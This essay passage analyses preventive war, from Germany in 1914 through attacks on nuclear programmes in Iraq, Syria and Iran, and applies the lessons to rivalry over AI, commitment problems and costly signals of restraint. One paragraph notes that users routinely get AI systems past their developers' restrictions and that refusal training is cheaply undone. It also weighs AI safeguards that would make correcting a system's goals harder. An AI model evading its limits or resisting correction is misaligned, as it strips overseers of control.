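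Alliances then made a local war very hard to contain. Germany feared that Austria-Hungary, its only dependable ally among the great powers, would collapse if it couldn't defeat Serbia. Poincaré's government was confident of Russian help in a war over Serbia, but less sure of it in a purely French quarrel. In 1913 Moltke had dropped the German plan for attacking Russia first, so when Russia mobilised, his only plan began with an invasion of Belgium and France. That invasion brought in Britain.

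### Resistance to a larger German army

Domestic politics still helps to explain why Germany expected to fall behind. The historian Niall Ferguson, whose work Trachtenberg discusses, argues that Germany could have afforded a much larger army. It spent only about 3.5% of its national income on defence. Germany's member states controlled most direct taxes, and the parties in the Reichstag disagreed about who should pay for more soldiers.

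Some of the resistance came from the army. In late 1912 Erich Ludendorff, a staff officer, wanted 300,000 more men. The war minister, Josias von Heeringen, objected partly because expansion would force the army to recruit officers from what he considered unsuitable social classes. The army law of 1913 provided fewer than half the men Ludendorff wanted.

An elite that wanted to keep control of the army therefore helped limit its size, and the army's weakness against Russia became an argument for fighting soon. On this account, threatened elites contributed to the war without wanting it, a more modest claim than Mayer's or Fischer's. It is hard to say how much difference their resistance made. Heeringen also had practical objections, and France responded to the 1913 law by keeping its conscripts for three years instead of two. A larger German increase might simply have accelerated the arms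 race.

### The British attack that never came

Germany became a rising rival to Britain at sea when it began building a large battle fleet in 1898. Tirpitz expected a period he called a danger zone, when the fleet would be big enough to alarm Britain but too small to defend itself. A British attack had a precedent in 1807, when Britain bombarded Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark, and seized the Danish fleet to keep France from getting it.

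Late in 1904, Admiral Sir John Fisher, the new professional head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should seize the German fleet at Kiel. Fisher told the journalist J. A. Spender that the king replied, "My God Fisher, you must be mad." Lord Selborne, the minister responsible for the navy, told the prime minister that Fisher had meant it.

Fisher may only have wanted to frighten Germany. The navy's records contain no sign that anyone even briefly studied such an attack. Fisher was also famously secretive, yet he told the story to a journalist he had just met. Newspapers with links to him were discussing the destruction of the German fleet at about the same time.

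German leaders took the danger of a British attack seriously. On Christmas Eve the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the British ambassador that many Germans thought Britain intended to attack. Emperor Wilhelm overruled Schlieffen and set aside troops to occupy Denmark if war broke out, to keep the Royal Navy out of the Baltic. He also sought an alliance with Russia. In February 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior British minister, said in a speech that the navy would strike before the other side had time to read that war had been declared. Hardly anyone in Britain noticed, but Wilhelm complained to the ambassador at once. British ministers thought the Germans absurdly sensitive. Britain had no plan to attack, but talk of a preventive attack had led Germany to plan the invasion of a neutral country.

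Britain could stay ahead of Germany by building more ships, so it never needed to attack. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and more heavily armed than older battleships that it made them obsolete, including Britain's own. This gave Germany a chance to compete more equally, but Britain outbuilt it and by 1914 had roughly three modern battleships for every two of Germany's. Britain also settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia, which let it keep more of its fleet near home.

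Taxes on the rich helped to pay for the ships. In 1909 the House of Lords, where landowners dominated, rejected the budget that contained these taxes. The Lords gave way after an election the following year, and Parliament then reduced their powers. Britain's landed elite had suffered a defeat over tax that Germany's elites avoided for most of the period, and Britain could afford to keep its naval lead without a war. The naval race still did harm by making Britain more hostile to Germany and more likely to support France in 1914.

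### How far technology was responsible

Russia's strength came largely from its population, which was about two and a half times Germany's, and from good harvests and French loans that helped its government pay for a larger army. But better railways would let Russia use that army much sooner in a war, so German planners worried about the date when the railways would be finished. Technology therefore explains the timing of German fears better than it explains the rivalry. The dispute with Serbia, which started the war, was about nationalism.

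Leaders also misunderstood what new weapons could do. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera emphasises German generals' faith in attack, which guided the Schlieffen Plan. But machine guns, barbed wire and rapid-firing artillery inflicted extremely heavy losses on attackers. If German leaders had relied on defence, a larger Russian army would have frightened them less. Russia's army collapsed in 1917, the year by which they had expected it to be too strong. However, misplaced confidence can't be the whole explanation, because Moltke and some of his colleagues doubted they could win quickly.

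The same elites and alliances had come through Balkan crises in 1908–09 and 1912–13 without a general war. Russia may have backed down in 1909 because its army was weaker then. But German fears about Russia were already strong by the end of 1912, and Germany still restrained Austria-Hungary in 1913, so although those fears made war more likely, they did not make it inevitable.

German leaders feared what Russia could do once its railway network caught up with Germany's, rather than railways themselves. They could see this coming because railways take years to build and Russia's parliament had to approve army funding.

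## When states have attacked a rival's nuclear programme

The United States never attacked the Soviet Union to stop it from building nuclear weapons, although the logic of preventive war implied that it should. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them eventually. It had a much larger advantage to lose than Germany had in 1914.

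The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries that had no nuclear weapons. He wrote it before the United States and Israel bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026.

### The American monopoly

The United States first offered to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no great power could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls later. In December a UN commission approved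 the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't work without Soviet consent.

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have had the United States give up its bombs in return for a promise. Distrust may not have been the only obstacle, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945 and might have rejected any plan.

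Some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union while the United States still had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces their reasoning to theories of air power, which held that no defence could stop every bomber, so the surest protection was to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off. General Orvil Anderson argued that an enemy committed an act of war merely by building a force intended to destroy the United States, so attacking that force was self-defence.

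In December 1947 a board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini, in the Pacific, recommended that the United States prepare to strike before an enemy could seriously harm it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, marked this recommendation for President Truman's attention and told him the decision was political. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson then recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post.

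Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace. Gentile warns that Truman was projecting a later policy of deterrence onto those years, when military planners mainly thought about how to win. But a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, and might unite the population behind its government. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe. The American monopoly on atomic weapons therefore did not guarantee the good chance of winning that makes an attack worthwhile in the two-period model.

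The temptation to attack persisted after the first Soviet test ended the American monopoly in August 1949, because the United States still had far more bombs for several years. Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) that worry about losing this lead influenced thinking among top officials. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs could threaten American cities. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this would betray the country's principles. President Eisenhower had raised a similar possibility in his 1953 letter, but later in 1954 he approved a policy that rejected preventive war.

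Waiting may have contributed to the Korean War. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South within a year of the first Soviet nuclear test, and some historians think the bomb made him bolder. Even so, that war was far smaller than the one Anderson recommended.

### China's bomb

President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, recalled him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's few nuclear facilities. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed such discussions as talk. But *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that officials began contingency plans for air attacks and considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan.

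Some of the proposals were reckless. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded in his diary that the idea of an "accidental drop" on Chinese facilities came up at a White House meeting in June 1963. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reports that the State Department left this passage out of its published records. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that the Joint Chiefs also studied options that included American nuclear weapons, and that Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike.

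The US government had considered force before anyone had carefully analysed what a Chinese bomb would change. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, studied the question in 1963 and concluded that the bomb would change little. The United States would remain overwhelmingly stronger, so China would probably go on supporting revolutions and fighting small border wars. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) gives his study most of the credit for American restraint. Burr and Richelson's account suggests it was one influence among several. The Soviet Union had refused to join an attack, and President Lyndon Johnson wanted to avoid a confrontation during the 1964 election campaign.

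China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected it to contain plutonium, but China had used enriched uranium. An attack aimed at the plutonium reactor might therefore not have stopped China from building its first bomb.

Johnson's forecast was much more accurate than Kennedy's. China did not use its bomb to dominate Asia, and by the early 1970s the United States was seeking it as a partner against the Soviet Union. In this case the fear of a power shift was much more dangerous than the shift itself, though one correct forecast doesn't show that threatened governments always exaggerate.

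In 1969 the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear programme. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in a border river that March, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration gave him no encouragement. By then China had a small nuclear arsenal and had tested a hydrogen bomb, in 1967. Its leaders left Beijing in October and put the army on alert, but border talks began the same month.

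Historians disagree about whether the Soviet threat was a bluff. If it was, it helped bring China into negotiations, but it also led China, which had nuclear weapons, to prepare for a surprise attack that the Soviet Union did not intend to make.

### Which programmes states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tested statistically what makes a state attack a nuclear programme or seriously consider it. Their data cover 1941 to 2000 and programmes in countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Three conditions made an attack, or serious thought of one, more likely:

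- the two countries had fought each other before;
- the country building the programme was highly autocratic;
- the two governments had very different foreign policy interests.

The estimate for past conflict is nearly three times its margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps' analysis in 2020 with the same data and code, and got the same figure. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test the choice of cases. There are also few cases, and many involve Iran, Iraq and Israel.

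Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking. Yet Fuhrmann's own history describes several governments that held back for these reasons. The discrepancy may arise because the study counts attacks that governments considered as well as those they carried out. A government that planned an attack but was deterred is therefore still counted as willing to attack.

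Programmes that nobody attacked help to separate these influences. The reasons in the table come mainly from Fuhrmann.

| Programme | What other states considered | Likely reason for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, early 1950s | The United States never considered an attack | The two were allies |
| Israel, 1967 | Egypt planned to destroy the Dimona reactor | Israel struck first and destroyed Egypt's air force |
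| South Africa, 1970s | The Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack | The United States did not agree |
| Pakistan, 1982–87 | India planned a strike with Israel and called one off at the last minute | India feared condemnation |
| Algeria | Israel left the programme alone | The two had never fought a major war |
| North Korea, 1991–94 | South Korea and then the United States considered bombing it | War looked too destructive, and a deal became available |

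Every country without nuclear weapons whose nuclear programme was attacked was undemocratic, even though democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also considered or built a bomb. Fuhrmann suggests that rivals expect autocrats to be less predictable. But alliances could explain part of the pattern, because several of these democracies were allied with the only countries strong enough to attack them.

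Most attacks also took place in wars that had begun for other reasons. Allied commandos, bombers and saboteurs attacked the German-controlled heavy-water plant in Norway during the Second World War, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr power station during their war in the 1980s. These attacks show that governments already at war will hit nuclear targets, but they are weaker evidence that a nuclear programme causes war.

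### Iraq after 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iran had bombed the reactor the year before but done little damage. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. The reactor was subject to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and the agency's head called the raid an attack on its inspections too.

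Iraq did not retaliate. It was already fighting Iran, and most of its forces could not reach Israel. For years the raid was the standard example of a successful preventive attack.

Critics think Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor made Iraq more dangerous. The political scientist Dan Reiter challenged the raid's success in 2005, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack created a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Before 1981, she found, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without a firm decision to do so. Inspectors and French engineers would have made it hard to divert plutonium from the reactor unnoticed. After the raid, Saddam ordered his scientists to enrich uranium in secret. Khidhir Hamza, one of those scientists, later said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000. Hamza is a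 poor witness, because he made alarming claims about Iraq before the 2003 war that proved false, but other evidence confirms that the programme grew greatly.

Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam wanted a bomb anyway, and that without the raid he could have pursued plutonium and enriched uranium together. France never rebuilt the reactor, and he had to rely on enrichment, which was slower and harder. A decade later Iraq still had no bomb. Fuhrmann, drawing on his work with Kreps in *Attacking the Atom*, also thinks past attacks delayed the programmes they hit.

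A raid can slow a programme while making its owner more determined, so both sides can be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has an even chance of using an inspected reactor to get a bomb within five years. A raid makes the country certain to try, but by a secret route that takes 12 years. The raid then lowers the chance that the country has a bomb eight years later from 50% to zero, but raises the chance that it has one after 13 years from 50% to 100%.

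Iraq's secret programme never reached the later stage, because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. American bombers damaged many nuclear sites in 1991 but missed others, partly because the United States didn't know they existed. UN inspectors found and dismantled most of what remained. They had a great advantage over the bombers because they could ask where things were and go back to check. Israel could not have foreseen these events in 1981, so they are weak support for the raid.

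### Syria in 2007

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy for his air force, but refused because attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause a severe backlash.

Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian nuclear reactor caused hardly any backlash. Few governments condemned it, and Syria bulldozed the site to hide what it had been. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. A state that used sabotage as a warning, as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), could not stay silent.

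Syria is not known to have restarted its nuclear programme after the attack. It was poorer than Iraq and had depended on North Korea for the reactor, and a civil war broke out in 2011. Islamic State captured the region around the reactor site during that war, which in hindsight is a strong argument for the attack. The case shows that a state does not always revive its programme in secret after an attack. But like Iraq, Syria had one essential facility and was not close to having a bomb, so a single raid could destroy most of its programme.

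### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran's programme was a much harder target. Iran has more than 30 nuclear facilities, several deep underground, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S., Israel Attack Iranian Nuclear Targets*. Israel began bombing them on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States attacked the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran denied wanting a bomb, and American intelligence agencies believed it had stopped work on a warhead in 2003. But Iran had enriched about 440 kilograms of uranium to 60%, close to the 90% that weapons need. If enriched further, this stock would be enough for about ten bombs.

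The attacks destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at the three enrichment sites, according to a think-tank estimate in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). They also wrecked the plant at Isfahan that turned uranium into metal. But the tunnels nearby, which may have held some of the enriched uranium, seemed largely intact, according to Michigan Public's *Obliterated?* (2025).

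President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme. American intelligence agencies thought the damage was more limited, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald. Before the attacks, the agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards that it would need nine months to a year.

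The attacks apparently delayed Iran by more than the six months or so that they added to the estimate of how long it would need to build a bomb. That estimate counts from the decision to build one. It was still nine months to a year in May 2026, almost a year after the attacks, so Iran had apparently not regained the time it lost. Iran could also fear that any attempt to rebuild would bring another attack.

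#### The second war

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of talks with Iran in Geneva. Trump gave Iran's nuclear programme as one of his main reasons. Leventoğlu and Slantchev had objected that models of preventive war treat fighting as final. Iran illustrates their point, because the first war left the uranium in place and so did not resolve the dispute that had caused it.

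The new campaign mainly targeted conventional forces and Iran's leaders. Israel also attacked some nuclear targets, and an attack on 27 March put the heavy-water plant at Khondab out of operation, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* (2026). Projectiles landed near the working reactor at Bushehr, and a fragment killed one of its staff. The IAEA detected no rise in radiation, but a direct hit could have caused a serious accident.

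The war did not change the American estimate of how quickly Iran could build a bomb. Many of the easy targets were already in ruins, and the remaining uranium was probably too deep for American weapons to reach. Some analysts think the estimate misses part of the damage. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told Reuters that Israel's killing of Iranian scientists had destroyed practical knowledge, making it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. An analysis in The Jerusalem Post argues that the two wars together delayed the danger by some years.

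Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, but it imposed heavy losses by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Fuhrmann had warned that it might do this. The United States blockaded Iranian ports. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), Vice President Vance blamed his party's defeat in the November 2026 elections on the war and the higher prices it caused.

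The two governments agreed a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June, but the memorandum soon broke down over the strait, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). On 1 December Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, complained of "no war, no peace", and Trump said the United States no longer needed a deal, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Iran cảnh báo ngừng xuất khẩu dầu* (2026). Trump had said days earlier that any new strike would hit Pickaxe Mountain, which the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* lists among the sites not attacked in June 2025.

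#### What inspectors can no longer see

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 attacks. It later let inspectors into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones, and the agency lost track of the enriched uranium, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Access worsened in 2026. By November, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station since the second war began, and the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

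The agency is particularly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never inspected. Iran told it about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. It had also noticed regular traffic near the tunnels where it thinks Iran keeps much of its uranium.

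Losing sight of a nuclear programme can cancel the benefit of slowing it, because a delay is worth much less to an attacker that can't tell when it ends. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country needs five months to build a bomb and inspectors would notice the work after one month, which leaves four months to respond. If an attack lengthens the work to ten months but ends inspections, and spies need eight months to notice, only two months remain. Spies and satellites may do better than this in Iran.

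Unlike Iraq, Iran isn't known to have started building a bomb in secret after being attacked. It now has a stronger motive to build one, since it was attacked twice while North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, was not. But it also has fewer machines and scientists, and its enemies have shown that they will attack again.

### How AI differs

In Fuhrmann's survey, the only attack on a nuclear-armed state came in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed. The United States and China, which lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons, so the closest precedents for an attack by one on the other are the American debates after 1949 and the Soviet threats of 1969. Neither led to an attack. This supports Burdette and Demelash's view that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely, although two cases are a small sample.

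By Fuhrmann and Kreps's measures, an American attack on a Chinese AI programme would be more likely because American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, China is an autocracy, and the two governments disagree on much of foreign policy. But the study leaves out targets that already have nuclear weapons, so it can't show how far China's arsenal would offset these factors. AI companies also rent computers in countries without nuclear weapons, where data centres are more exposed to attack, as Iran's attacks in the Gulf showed.

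Most of AI's infrastructure is commercial and spread over many sites, whereas Iraq and Syria each had one essential nuclear facility and a few plants did all of Iran's known enrichment. An AI company can move work between data centres, and an attack on one would also cut off banks, hospitals and shops that use the same machines, perhaps including some in the attacker's own country. Advanced chip manufacturing is more concentrated, with much of it in Taiwan. Destroying those factories would slow everyone's future progress, including the attacker's, but existing chips would keep running.

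Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium would also be harder to replace than a trained AI model, because the uranium took years to produce, whereas a developer can keep spare copies of a model. An attacker would therefore have to strike before or during training, when there is the least evidence of what the model could do. Israel faced a similar deadline in Iraq and Syria, because bombing a reactor after it had started up could have spread radioactive material. Both deadlines encourage states to attack early, while the evidence is still uncertain.

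Evidence about a rival's progress would probably be worse for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI progress is harder to observe. American analysts misjudged China's first bomb and American bombers missed Iraqi nuclear sites, even though they had reactors and enrichment plants to look for. The mistaken attacks that Debs and Monteiro describe are therefore a greater worry for AI than for the weapons they studied.

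Governments also have no agreed limit for AI like those in nuclear agreements. Iran accepted a 3.67% limit on enrichment in 2015, and 60% was clearly far above it. Such limits gave diplomats something definite to negotiate about. They did not prevent the attacks on Iran, and inspections did not protect Osirak, because rivals still had to guess what the owner intended. Without an agreed limit, a government that wanted to justify an attack on an AI project would have to invent its own, and its rival would have had no chance to comply.

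An AI developer that survived an attack would probably become more secretive, as Iraq and Iran did. Companies that now publish safety tests and let in outside evaluators might stop, and a government might move the work to military sites. It is less clear whether the developer would also work faster. Iraq hired many more people after 1981 but had to use a slower method, and Iran apparently made little progress in the year after its centrifuges were destroyed. An AI project that lost its chips could be slowed similarly. One that lost only a building would have less reason to slow down, and would know that its rival was willing to attack.

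## Whether those who stand to lose can be reassured

If a technology makes the world richer, the people who gain from it could pay those who lose, and everyone could end up better off. Suppose a new machine would earn its owners 50 and cost a guild of craftsmen 10. If the owners paid the guild 20 to accept the machine, the guild would come out 10 ahead and the owners 30 ahead. By the same reasoning, a country falling behind in AI should prefer a share of the profits to a war.

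Compensation hasn't always worked. Many of Japan's samurai rebelled even though the government had given them bonds in place of their stipends.

### Why the winners can't simply pay

According to the Coase theorem, people will make such deals if property rights are clear and contracts cost nothing to make and enforce. They will bargain their way to the arrangement that produces the most, whoever owned what at the start. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, asks whether politics works the same way. If it did, even a selfish ruler would choose the policies that made his country richest and then take a share of the gains.

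Acemoglu thinks promises of compensation are unreliable in politics because of a commitment problem: nobody can enforce a contract with the people in power. The state enforces most contracts, so whoever controls it can break their own. A ruler who stays in power can't guarantee that he won't take more later, and one who gives up power can't make his former subjects keep paying him.

Acemoglu argues that bad policies come more from conflicts of interest than from honest mistakes about what is good for a country. If he is right, better information about a technology won't be enough to end resistance, because it doesn't make promises easier to enforce.

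A ruler may still keep his word to protect his reputation. Suppose he has promised to take only 30% of a yearly output of 100. If he seized everything, he would gain an extra 70 this year, but people would stop investing and he would lose his 30 in every later year. He should keep the promise if he expects to rule for at least three more years after this one.

A sudden windfall makes the promise harder to keep. In Acemoglu's model, the deal breaks down if current output grows too large, because the ruler would rather seize it. If output in the example rose to 300 for one year, the ruler would gain an extra 210 by taking it all, and the lost revenue would take seven years to cancel that gain. AI could bring such a windfall. It could also remove most of the penalty for breaking promises, since a ruler whose machines did most of the work would lose little if his subjects stopped investing.

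*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which groups reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if only some players could do so. This supports Acemoglu's explanation, although players in a laboratory can rely on the experimenter to enforce their commitments, and governments have no such enforcer.

### When there is much more to share

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks AI could make people less willing to fight over shares of resources. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he considers what would happen if AI multiplied the world's resources by 1,000. He calls a future "Paretotopian" if almost everyone would be better off in it than they are today.

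His argument depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. Benefit is often measured by the logarithm of what someone has, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same. Suppose two rivals share resources worth 1, which AI will increase to 1,000. An even split gives each 500, and the base-10 logarithm of 500 is 2.70. If they fight, and each has an even chance of ending up with 900 or 100, the fight is worth an average of (2.95 + 2.00) / 2 = 2.48 to each. Both should prefer to share, even if the fighting destroys nothing.

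But they should also prefer to share if there is no growth. With resources still at 1, an even split is worth −0.30 to each and the same gamble is worth −0.52, so fighting leaves each of them 0.22 worse off with or without growth. Drexler accepts that a logarithm gives a doubling of wealth the same value at any scale, but he adds that most real people would be much keener to go from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million.

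The growth matters more if a fight could prevent it. The table uses the same measure to show how much each outcome would improve the position of a rival that now has half of everything.

| Total resources after growth | Gain from an even share | Gain from a 90% share | Gain from a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 0 | 0.26 | −0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.43 | −0.52 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 3.26 | 2.30 |

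Suppose one rival could take 90% of all resources, but only by risking a conflict that would prevent the growth and leave both where they started. If resources were going to grow by half, the attempt would be worthwhile as long as the chance of conflict was below 59%. If they were going to grow a thousandfold, an 8% chance would make it a bad idea. The weaker rival would also have a strong reason to avoid war, because even a tenth of the new total would be 200 times what it has today.

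This is a good argument against fighting over wealth, but states also fight over security. A country with 100 could be very rich and still unable to defend itself against a neighbour with 900. Drexler asserts that states could defend themselves securely despite unequal resources, but he leaves the argument for this to other work. If he is wrong, the weaker country could lose everything. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so on this measure no amount of growth could compensate for even a small chance of total loss.

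Growth also can't satisfy everyone who wants power, since only one party can govern a country and only one country can be the strongest. Cotton-Barratt warns that many people value power for its own sake. Drexler thinks great wealth would make differences in status easier to bear, but he agrees that the desire for power over others would remain a problem.

Finally, governments have to expect the growth before they decide whether to fight. The world economy has typically grown by about 3.5% a year, and a thousandfold increase at that rate would take 200 years. A government that expects ordinary growth, or that takes each year's decision separately, is closer to the first two rows of the table. It may also be hard to persuade a rival that AI will bring enormous wealth without persuading it that AI will bring enormous military power too, which would give it a reason to attack.

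### Promising not to use an overwhelming advantage

A threatened state may therefore care more about its survival than about its share of the profits. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if it had AI that would let it do so easily. This strategy, which they call restraint, doesn't require the United States to stop developing AI or to share it.

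American companies, not the government, are building the most advanced systems, but rivals may see little difference. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the maker of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. They also argue that the purpose of restraint is to spare the United States a preventive war, not to do its rivals a favour.

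#### Four kinds of costly signal

Any government can claim to be peaceful, so a rival will look for actions that a government with hostile plans would be unwilling to take. Political scientists call these costly signals. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, which sorts the signals by when a state loses something by sending them and whether its later behaviour changes the size of the loss.

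| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | The penalty may be too small |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money for research on making AI respect that pledge | A hostile state would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying for that research every year | A hostile state would pay too |
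| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds as security | The assets may be worth less than domination |

Sunk and instalment costs are poor ways to show restraint because a hostile state has more reason to bear them than a peaceful one. Both want to avoid a preventive attack, but the hostile state also expects to dominate its rivals if it gets through the dangerous period. It would therefore bear any cost that a peaceful state would, so its rivals couldn't tell which kind of state it was.

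Tying hands works in principle if a hostile government would lose at least as much by breaking its promise as it would gain from domination. A public pledge probably falls far short of that. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a state that could dominate them all would have little need of their cooperation. It would still have a worse reputation for ruling by force than if it had simply grown rich from AI, but Patell and Guest doubt that this loss would be enough.

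#### Changes in power and in intentions

Patell and Guest identify two problems that affect every signal. First, the power shift itself can weaken penalties, because one that looks enormous now may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. Second, intentions change, because voters replace their leaders and leaders who seemed modest may become more ambitious when domination is within reach.

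A simple formula shows how damaging the second problem can be. Let p be the chance that a peaceful government turns hostile by the time it has the advantage, V the loss to its rival if it then uses that advantage, and c the loss to the rival from a preventive war. Waiting costs the rival pV on average, so it should hold back only if

p ≤ c / V.

If losing its independence would be ten times as bad as a war, the rival should attack when p is above 10%. The United States holds a presidential election every four years, so a rival could easily think the chance was higher than that. But a nuclear war might be almost as bad as losing independence. If c were 8 and V were 10, the rival should attack only if p were above 80%. Nuclear deterrence therefore makes promises more useful, because even a much less convincing promise can prevent an attack.

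#### Making domination impossible

A state could also try to remove its own ability to dominate others, through steps that Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. For example, it could make sure that its AI systems lacked the skills to design decisive weapons, or that they refused to design them even on its own orders.

Developers can't yet reliably limit what their AI systems will do. Users regularly get the systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and someone with access to a model's internal settings can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Rivals would also have to confirm that the systems they knew about had these limits and that there were no secret systems without them. To rule out secret systems, they might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States.

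Even an AI system that refused to design weapons might invent materials or manufacturing methods that made new weapons possible, or help to build a successor without the same limits. A government could try to prevent such a successor by making each system pass its limits on to the next. But developers may need to change an AI system's goals to correct a dangerous mistake, and this safeguard would, by design, make that harder. It could also make bad principles permanent.

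### Chips held abroad and weapons that can't strike first

The United States could take some steps towards restraint without new technology. It could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that describe how its AI models should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over the use of force. A 2014 bill to strengthen Congress's role in decisions about war covered combat operations that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. A similar bill might not cover an attack using advanced AI, which could be over much sooner and involve no soldiers.

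Patell and Guest doubt that these steps would be enough if rivals were badly frightened, so they also consider more drastic ones. They stress that the following two are speculative and far beyond what the US government would accept today.

#### Chips in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds an asset and returns it only if its owner keeps an agreement. The United States could put a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it broke a promise not to attack a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Chips work better than cash because the owner can keep using them, so the arrangement could last indefinitely. Cash would have to go back to the United States at some point, which could then attack without forfeiting it.

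The plan could fail if the chips held abroad were worth too little. If the United States kept four-fifths of its computing power at home, losing the rest might not deter a government that expected to dominate the world. Keeping a larger share abroad would be a stronger guarantee, but Congress would be less likely to agree to it. The chips could also lose value as AI made it cheaper to produce more.

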